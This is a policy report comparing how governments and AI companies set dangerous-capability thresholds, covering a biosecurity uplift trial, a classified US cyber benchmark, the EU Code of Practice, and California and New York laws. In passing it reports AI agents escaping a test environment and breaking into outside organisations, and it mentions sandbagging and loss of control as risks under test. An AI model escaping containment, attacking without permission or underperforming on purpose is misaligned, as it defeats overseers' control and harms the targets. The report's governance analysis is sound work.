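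The trial was too small to answer its question because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results make a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined person would, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models are also now more than a year old.

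Even so, the result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. They had some reason to expect a gap, since OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AISI's study of written instructions had also found a large effect. Writing down a procedure is a different skill from carrying it out, so AISI's result is compatible with the trial's, but together they suggest that a government tester who relied on written work would overstate the danger from novices.

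The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the trial together with the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design and run the study. The funders had no authority over the design, and random assignment, blind assessment and a measure fixed in advance would have made the result difficult to bias. Some suspicion is still reasonable, because a finding of little uplift is good news for these companies. But industry is more likely to have influenced the choice of question, since a funder can decide to pay for a study of novices and not one of experts.

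A government could easily have paid for the trial instead, since it cost $1.9 million. The main constraint was staff, because the trial took a team of four more than a year. Companies launched four new leading models during the trial itself, so a trial of this kind is too slow to fit into the few weeks a company usually leaves between finishing a model and releasing it. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), suggests that AI safety institutes could run such trials, ideally about every six months, to check whether the faster tests are measuring the right thing.

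### Whether novices are the right people to worry about

The trial also intensified an older disagreement about the threat model. Some critics think trained biologists and state programmes are more dangerous than beginners, and that AI will help these skilled groups first.

Hong and colleagues offer some support for this view, though they studied novices. Experts can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and fit a good suggestion into work already under way, which beginners often can't do. In the trial, models frequently gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and the people using them were poorly placed to notice. Most participants failed for lack of hands-on skill, which a trained biologist already has. The anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known biological attack in recent American history, also fit the critics' account, because the FBI concluded that a scientist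 at an army laboratory had sent them.

If the critics are right, the companies' thresholds are in the wrong order. OpenAI treats help to novices as the first warning and help to experts as the second, but a model might give an expert serious help with a new threat while being little use to a novice. There is also a gap between the two levels, because a model that made an expert much faster at producing a known threat would not clearly reach either. A company has a commercial reason to leave that gap open, since it hopes to sell models that make trained biologists faster.

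The main argument for watching novices is that there are vastly more people without training than with it, so even a small chance of success for each could add up. Experts also work in institutions where colleagues and security checks might expose them, and they could already do some harm without AI, so a model may add less to what they can do. State programmes have their own laboratories and staff, and they can run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers, beyond the reach of any company's safeguards. AISI estimates that these models are only four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. A company that wants to reduce the danger from its own chatbot may therefore sensibly start with the people its safeguards can stop.

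That last argument explains the companies' choice better than it justifies a government's. A state has to worry about threats that no company can block, and it has police and intelligence services as well as software filters. Forecasters also seem to doubt that novices make up most of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift for novices. Presumably they think much of the danger comes from other people, from accidents, or from steps outside the trial, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

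Few people know how to test how much AI helps experts. METR's author, who wants such studies to begin now, points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit than students. Success at new research is also harder to score than success at an established procedure, and a study that helps experts do potentially dangerous work needs much closer oversight. Testing novices is appealing partly because their results can be measured. That is a fair reason to have started with novices, but it doesn't justify treating a reassuring result about them as a result about biological weapons in general.

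The UK AI Security Institute has started to look beyond how much chatbots help novices. It says it will measure help to a wider range of users, and in October 2026 it published two studies of other risks. One tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialised biological tools from limited published information, which helps show whether restricting access to those tools works. The other found that removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, though further training might undo it.

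### Dividing the expertise

In these fields, as in others, the company knows its own model best and also sees what people ask it to do. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). The company's records show who is making such attempts. No government test would have found those users, because a test measures only what a model could do for someone.

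The state knows more than AI companies about nuclear and biological danger. Much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is secret, and the NNSA decides who may have it. The state's advantage in biology is narrower, because most of the science is public and university researchers described the threat from novices before any company framework did. But intelligence services are better placed than anyone else to know which groups and governments have tried to make such weapons and what stopped them. That evidence is needed to settle whether novices or experts are the greater concern.

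A biological version of the NNSA's list would be harder to write because much legitimate medical research resembles dangerous research. A government could still share some of its secret knowledge in a form that a company can use, as the NNSA did. For example, it could tell a company which kinds of people to design its tests around without revealing how it knows. When a government instead tests a model against a company's threshold for novices, it relies on the company to judge who is dangerous, the part of the test to which the company can contribute least.

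## The United States sets a classified threshold of its own

The US government has written its own classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, after Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws alarmed officials. Having the government write the threshold ought to remove the worry that companies set their own pass mark, but outsiders can't read it as they could the threshold OpenAI wrote for GPT-6 Astra.

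### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Defense acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The three departments must also decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, has only a consulting role.

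The order does not define "covered frontier model", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out to Congress in July. The think tank IAPS said that nobody outside government knew which factors would decide whether a model was covered or how much officials would publish.

The order has the director of the NSA make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has crossed it, or both.

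A company with a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. The public may wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. Even 30 days is long by current standards, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

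Crossing this threshold has mild consequences. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model, but section 3 requires none for a covered frontier model. The only obligation is to let the government examine the model first, and it applies only to developers that have volunteered. Under its own terms, the section also cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence for new models.

The threat model is also narrower than the companies'. It covers hacking but not biology, persuasion or the automation of AI research. It concerns what a model can do, whereas AISI's supply-chain simulations tested whether Astra would attack strangers without permission. A benchmark that followed the order closely could measure a model's hacking skill correctly and still not detect that it would carry out unauthorized attacks.

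### How voluntary the arrangement is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, another part of the Commerce Department showed that the government could take a model off the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive and gave it ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide.

This account is one side's version. It comes from the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the government's records. Protect Democracy says nobody had ever used that export-control power on access to an AI model. The government first restored access to Mythos 5 only for partners it trusted, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Protect Democracy also believes OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had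 vetted.

Companies deciding whether to volunteer for testing will take those ninety minutes into account. The ban on mandatory licensing gives them limited reassurance, because it restricts only how officials may interpret section 3 and doesn't affect export-control law. The testing centre has no known power to hold back a model, but its parent department can do so, at least temporarily.

The directive also came seven weeks before the classified threshold was due, so Commerce wasn't relying on a finished rule that Anthropic could have consulted beforehand.

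### What companies contributed

There is no public evidence that AI companies helped draft the benchmarks. The order gives that job to government agencies and mentions developers there only as possible recipients of the assessments, "as appropriate". Companies have a bigger role in the separate voluntary framework for submitting models, because the order tells officials to design it "with AI developers".

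The reporting fits this division. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the US was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies by early July. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. The White House then invited leading companies to a meeting on 4 August to go over it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). None of these reports shows that a company influenced the benchmarks.

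The NSA could have started from public hacking challenges like those in the o1 test, or from OpenAI's published definition of Critical, and outsiders wouldn't know. Outsiders can trace a task in the UK's tests to METR, or a tool to Anthropic, because AISI publishes where they came from.

Companies have had a more visible influence on who gets early access. The government said it was withholding the names of trusted partners because the list derives from confidential customer lists given to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. Early users of a powerful model may therefore largely be its developer's existing customers. That could be sensible, since an electricity company that already uses a model can put it to work quickly, but it could also turn a security programme into a benefit for good customers. Outsiders can't tell which without the selection criteria.

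### A framework that is final but unpublished

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said the framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it wasn't classified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Five weeks later the White House still hadn't released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy had asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government first released 132 pages of records. The AI commentator Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished to get anything so quickly but thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The administration still declined to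 produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary by a little-known site, lists what the government is holding back:

- the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July
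- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, sent between 25 June and 17 September

The messages list partners that could use "a covered model" before its release. So the government apparently began treating at least one model as covered before finishing the framework. It hasn't said which model.

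The government is withholding the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, although the official had said in August that the framework was unclassified. The final document may repeat some of the classified thresholds, or officials may have classified it later. The government's other grounds include a law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of the president's deliberations.

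### One official as standard-setter and verifier

The best-developed criticism of the order itself is the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu. She reads the ambiguous word "determination" broadly, to mean that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She objects that no outsider has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake, and that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

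Even if she has read the wording too broadly, there is still no outside check. On the narrower reading, the director sets the threshold and some other part of the government applies it.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres, laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. The Defense Department would designate some of these centres to assess the standards, but officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what the partners do.

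The laboratories suit the job because they already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so unlike some private evaluators, they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but thinks both are manageable.

The weakness of Liu's plan is that these laboratories depend on the government instead. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A good laboratory would probably tell its sponsor in private that a benchmark was broken, and that alone would make the plan worthwhile. It is less likely to say publicly that the NSA had set the threshold too high. The plan would make the test more accurate but not much more accountable to the public, although published criteria for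 trusted partners would help.

### How much of the secrecy is justified

There are strong reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Leaked tasks could end up in a model's training data, which is why AISI keeps some of its own hacking tasks private. A hacking benchmark written by the NSA might also reveal which attacks the agency knows about and which it fears most. And a developer could aim just below the threshold if it were published.

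Critics mostly accept this secrecy. Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), concedes that parts of the framework itself may need to stay secret. Its 28 signatories include the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. The critics want the procedure made public: what companies agree to, who takes part, how partners qualify and what law allows it.

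It is much harder to see why a foreign hacker would benefit from knowing those things. A government can publish the rules of a test without publishing the questions. AISI nearly did this with Zero Energy, which it described in detail but kept private.

The government has been more secretive about its review than OpenAI was after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' work. They found that some 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy argues that researchers now trying to prevent a repeat can't find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure.

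### What a state-written threshold fixes

A threshold set by the NSA addresses the most basic complaint about borrowing thresholds from AI companies. The agency sells no models and has its own experts in attacking computer networks, so it doesn't need OpenAI to tell it how much hacking ability is too much. A company also can't change the government's threshold by rewriting its own safety framework.

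But the threshold could still be a bad one, and the public would have little chance of noticing. If the NSA had set it far too high, few models would be covered and the government would announce nothing. The public would see the same thing if the threshold were sound and most models were harmless. Anyone can read OpenAI's definition and see that Zero Energy supports the Critical rating only in part, but the public can't check the NSA's threshold this way.

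The companies are the outsiders most likely to learn how the government rated their models. A company would complain if the government covered its model unfairly, but it would have good reason to keep quiet if a lax threshold missed a dangerous one. Mistakes that are too strict therefore have a good chance of being corrected, while mistakes that are too lenient may last for years.

Secrecy can bring back the problem that a state threshold was meant to solve. The companies with access to the framework are the largest ones. AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely missed out on the preview. ARI's coalition warns that a framework shared only with the biggest companies may "enable regulatory capture".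 This is plausible, because officials who can discuss a rule with only six or so companies will hear only those companies' problems, and a smaller developer can't object to a requirement it has never seen.

None of this proves that anyone has captured the framework, but an easy safeguard would be to show all of it, including the thresholds, to members of Congress with the right clearance. Protect Democracy said in September that Congress hadn't seen the rules.

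### The White House accord and its auditors

By contrast, the administration has let the companies set the standards for their own safety controls. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings.

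The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Under the schedule reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene the board committee. The commitments are voluntary, and the audits have no deadline.

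For now, the companies seem to write most of the criteria that the auditors apply. The standards due in January are internal ones, and the published schedule doesn't give any government body the job of writing or approving them. An auditor who checks a company against its own standard can establish whether the company does what it promised, which is useful because voluntary promises often go unkept, but can't show whether the company promised enough.

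The order of the deadlines is also strange, because each company hires its auditor a month before it has to have the standards. The auditor may be tempted to help write them, which might produce better standards, but the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns of almost the same problem. She welcomes the accord but says nobody has defined who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, which she calls a critical gap. She points out that two companies could both keep their promise, one with a thorough audit and the other with a superficial one. An assessor might agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it, and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

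Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and she recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would bring business to firms like hers and keep out some competitors. Her interest is a good reason to be careful about her recommendations but a much weaker reason to doubt that the gap exists, because the schedule sets when a company must hire an auditor but not what kind.

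Her remedy is for assessors to use "defined criteria" and explain their methods, but she doesn't say who should define the criteria, which is the main question. The accounting profession can supply some of them. Desai mentions a new service that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Tests like these might show that a company's controls work as designed. They are unlikely to settle how much hacking ability a model may have before its developer has to hold it back, and accountants aren't really the right people to decide that.

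The accord would be stronger if the auditors could use the government's own threshold. An auditor with clearance could check whether a company had submitted every model that came near that threshold. But the auditors' work and the NSA's classified process appear to be separate, with no publicly known connection between them.

### The testing centre's new name and reporting line

The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

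The concern here is political influence over test results rather than capture by industry. A centre inside a measurement agency is credible because people expect it to publish the same results regardless of who benefits. But the White House has other interests in these companies. It negotiated the accord with them, and in February it ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses. It might find a bad test result inconvenient if the company is cooperating, or useful if it isn't. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed or suppressed a result, and close contact with the centre could have an innocent purpose, such as getting urgent findings to people who can act on them.

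The informality is itself a problem, though. If a law or published order had moved the centre under the White House, Congress could ask what the new supervisors are allowed to do. An informal request sets no stated limits, and even the staff may be unsure whether they can refuse.

The change would also matter less if another US agency published comparable tests, but the NSA's are classified. If the centre becomes less open than it was about o1, outsiders will be able to check very little of the large amount of testing the US does.

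### What Congress could change

Congress could replace much of this with a law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that members consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests of some models before release. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, would cover transparency, assessment and security testing for the most advanced models.

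The Congressional Research Service sees gaps in a voluntary scheme, where a major developer can decline to take part. A legal duty to test would close those gaps but would not by itself settle who defines the tests, since the law could let either the NSA or the developer set the threshold. Knowing how the present framework works would help members of Congress choose between those options, and ARI's coalition gave this as one of its reasons for asking the president to release the framework.

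## Europe, California and New York hold companies to thresholds they write

The European Union, California and New York require AI companies to have safety frameworks. Each company writes its own capability thresholds and is then legally bound by them. The EU's regulator can also test a model and fine its maker, which neither AISI nor the US testing centre can do.

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. They must assess and mitigate the risks, but the Act gives little detail about how. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse, as Meta did that month, have to show it some other way.

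### Four risks that signatories can't drop

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
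- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The Code requires signatories to address persuasion and cyberattack even if their voluntary frameworks leave them out. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, and Anthropic left cyberattack out of its 2026 policy. The Code's definitions are also broader than most company thresholds. For weapons and cyberattack, they include lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the damage attackers could do. A model that gave real help to trained biologists but not to novices could therefore still fall under the weapons definition.

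Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the Code suggests areas to consider, including discrimination, privacy and concentration of power. The company decides which of these risks its model poses, so it has much more freedom here than with the four named risks.

### Tiers that each company defines

For each named risk, the company defines "systemic risk tiers", the Code's term for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current capabilities. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that approach is good enough. It must leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or safeguards that fail. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

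The Code sets no acceptable level of risk, either as a number of deaths or as a probability, so two companies could set very different tiers for cyberattack and both follow the procedure. This is management-based regulation, like the meat plants' plans, but without a legal limit.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that because a company has to set its tiers in advance, it can't relax its tolerance when a profitable model turns out to be dangerous. That is better than having no tiers, but the company doesn't have to finalise its framework until two weeks before release, and it can revise the tiers later if it records what changed and why.

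Industry practice also affects the Code's quality standards. The Code defines "best practice" as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of these models. But for evaluations it asks for at least the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, so a company can't defend a weak test just by showing that its rivals use the same one.

### The tests and the outside evaluators

The Code sets standards for whatever tests a company chooses, but it names no test that every company has to run and sets no pass mark. The results have to be reproducible and informative about how the model behaves outside the test. Testers have to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

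The company puts the results in a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The company has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It also has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. The Office could use these samples to look for signs of poor elicitation without running the test again.

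Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. The company chooses them, but they can't depend on it financially, and they decide whether to publish their findings. A company can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

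OpenAI and Anthropic would have difficulty using the second exception for cyberattack, since several evaluators already test their models. It may be easier to use for manipulation, where fewer people know how to run the tests. The Commission is still deciding which evaluators count as qualified. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), it promised to propose criteria and noted that most of the leading evaluators are outside the EU.

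### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed nine independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, to lead the drafting of the safety chapter. The drafting took nine months, and companies, civil society groups and other experts commented on each of several drafts. For the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters collected comments through a survey, working groups and workshops for the companies.

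The companies had plenty of chances to influence the Code, but they didn't write it. Much of its structure comes from company practice and from METR, including the frameworks themselves and the idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds. The drafters may simply have thought this was the best approach available. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had co-written *From Principles to Rules*, and the Code closely follows the paper's advice to start with principles.

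### What the AI Office can do

The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with a company about how it assesses and reduces risk. If those aren't enough, the Office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, and require safeguards. It can also ask a company to restrict a model or take it off the market.

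The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations over the summer. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor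 the use of their models.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment. Under the Code, companies should manage risk during development, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law. The Office seems only to have asked questions so far.

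### The Office's own tests and thresholds

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office enforces definitions it has little power over. Companies still decide much of what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She wants a public list of these choices, so that each company has to show which ones it made.

The Office is also paying for an alternative. In its tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, it asks contractors for threat models, "corresponding thresholds" and new tests that only the Commission can see. The work covers the Code's four risks and a fifth category, sociotechnical risks. The EU AI Act Newsletter puts the budget at €9.08 million, enough for about five laboratory trials like the one with 153 novices, so the Office will have to rely mostly on cheaper tests.

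The non-profit FAR.AI leads the three-year project on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the partners, including SecureBio, which tests biological risks, and SaferAI, which studies risk management. GovAI is a subcontractor. SecureBio will adapt some of its existing tests, including one on virology, and write new ones to fill gaps (SecureBio, 2026). It had already won a contract from the US testing centre, so Europe and the US may end up with similar biology tests that neither copied from an AI company.

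The Office could eventually compare a company's tiers with these thresholds, but it has published none so far. The tender describes them as a guide for further work on evaluations, not as limits that companies must obey. The Commission also plans a separate EU centre for evaluating models, including their hacking abilities, but not until 2027.

Some contractors have been involved in the Code from the start, including Technopolis Group, which helped the Office prepare it before winning the work on sociotechnical risks. A small number of people are therefore writing the rules, designing the tests and advising the regulator, and they could easily share blind spots. This isn't industry capture, since none of these groups sells advanced models.

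### A worked example: a lenient tier for cyberattack

Suppose a company reserves its top cyber tier for models that can take over a large company's network without human help while a security team defends it. Its new model takes over AISI's Zero Energy range every time, but nobody was defending that range, so the company says the model is below the tier and releases it with ordinary safeguards. The Office thinks the tier is too lenient.

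1. The Office reads the framework. The company has to send an unredacted copy within five working days of finalising it. If it finalises the framework two weeks before release, the Office may have only a week with it before the model goes on sale. The company doesn't have to wait for approval.

2. The Office asks the company to justify the tier. It has a good argument here, because the Code's definition of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for people. A tier that counts only attacks without human help leaves this out. The Office could also ask what safety margin the company used.

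3. If the company won't change the tier, the Office can formally demand documents and more test samples. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines.

4. If the answers are still not enough, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also do this if its scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model and even its source code.

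5. The Office can then require stronger safeguards or ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company, which can challenge the decision in court.

The hardest part for the Office is showing that the tier is wrong. Its own test could show that the model is very good at hacking, but the company might agree and say that this much ability is acceptable, and the Code contains no figure that would settle the argument.

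The Office could still challenge a company that followed the Code, because following it isn't conclusive evidence of complying with the Act. It could argue that the company failed in its basic duty to mitigate the risk, even if it completed every step. It could also point to stricter tiers at other companies, but that would work badly if the whole industry, rather than one careless company, had become lenient. The Office's own threshold would help most in that case, which is a good reason to finish the one it is paying for.

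### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Both set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
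| Harm the company has to address | Four named risks, with no figures | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Who writes the capability thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| Who checks | AI Office | Attorney general; an emergency agency receives incident reports | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |
| Can it test the model? | Yes | No | No |
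| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The states' figures are much lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. By setting them, the states have publicly stated how much harm is too much, which is part of what Khlaaf and Myers West asked for. But California's law doesn't specify how likely the harm would have to be. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk, which could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

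The figures determine which risks a company's framework has to address, but not when the company has to hold a model back. The company still decides which capabilities would make a model pose such a risk, and what to do about it.

California's definition is narrower than the EU's in some ways. It covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and models that escape their developer's control, but not persuasion. It counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that made a human hacker far more effective could fall outside the definition.

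The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The ban would have let a court rule that a company's threshold was too high, which neither state's law clearly allows now, though courts might have taken years to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

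No state body in California or New York tests models. The officials who enforce these laws depend on companies' publications and incident reports, and on whistleblowers. As with the White House accord, the main check is whether a company kept to its own standard.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to pausing development at a precise threshold could be fined if it carries on, but if it says only that it "may consider" a pause, it's very hard to show that it broke its commitment. California requires a company to publish its reasons for any major change to its framework, which may embarrass a company that weakens one, but the law doesn't require the reasons to be good.

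### How much the frameworks promise

These laws work only as well as the frameworks they rely on, and in December 2025 those frameworks were weak. The SaferAI paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

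They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of each company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The large gap in governance is the least excusable, because companies don't need new science to appoint a senior risk officer or use internal auditors. Other industries have done both for decades. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A low score on risk analysis is easier to excuse because analysing AI risks is a newer problem.

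The laws leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the companies mostly haven't done so. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks.

The scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. They mostly checked whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, and scoring took a fair amount of judgement. SaferAI also helped develop the standard behind the criteria and has since won part of the EU contract to write thresholds. But it published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can challenge any it thinks are wrong.

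The scores are also a year old. OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate governance documents, and the EU's demand for measurable tiers may have made those documents more precise than the voluntary policies that SaferAI scored.

### Whether companies can keep the rules up to date

Defenders of company-written thresholds can reply that legislatures are too slow to write them, and the AI Act is a good example. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Only a handful of models had reached that level when the Act passed. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, the people who led the drafting warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, though they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

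Company frameworks can change much faster than the Code. The Code requires a signatory to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or a new ability makes it inadequate. The drafters suggested updating the Code about every two years. Even a yearly review is slow, because a model can go from failing a cyber range to beating it every time within months.

But a company can lower its standards as quickly as it can raise them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The Code requires companies to record each change, which should make weakened commitments easier to spot, but the public may see only a summary of the framework.

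The need for speed is a good reason to keep detailed thresholds out of a statute, but a weaker reason to let companies write them, because a regulator can also publish guidance and revise it every few months. The drafters asked the AI Office to do this, and said it would need many more technical staff, including 100 people in its AI safety unit. They said it would also need a team to follow new developments, a job nobody had when they wrote in July 2025.

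## What happened when banks measured their own risk

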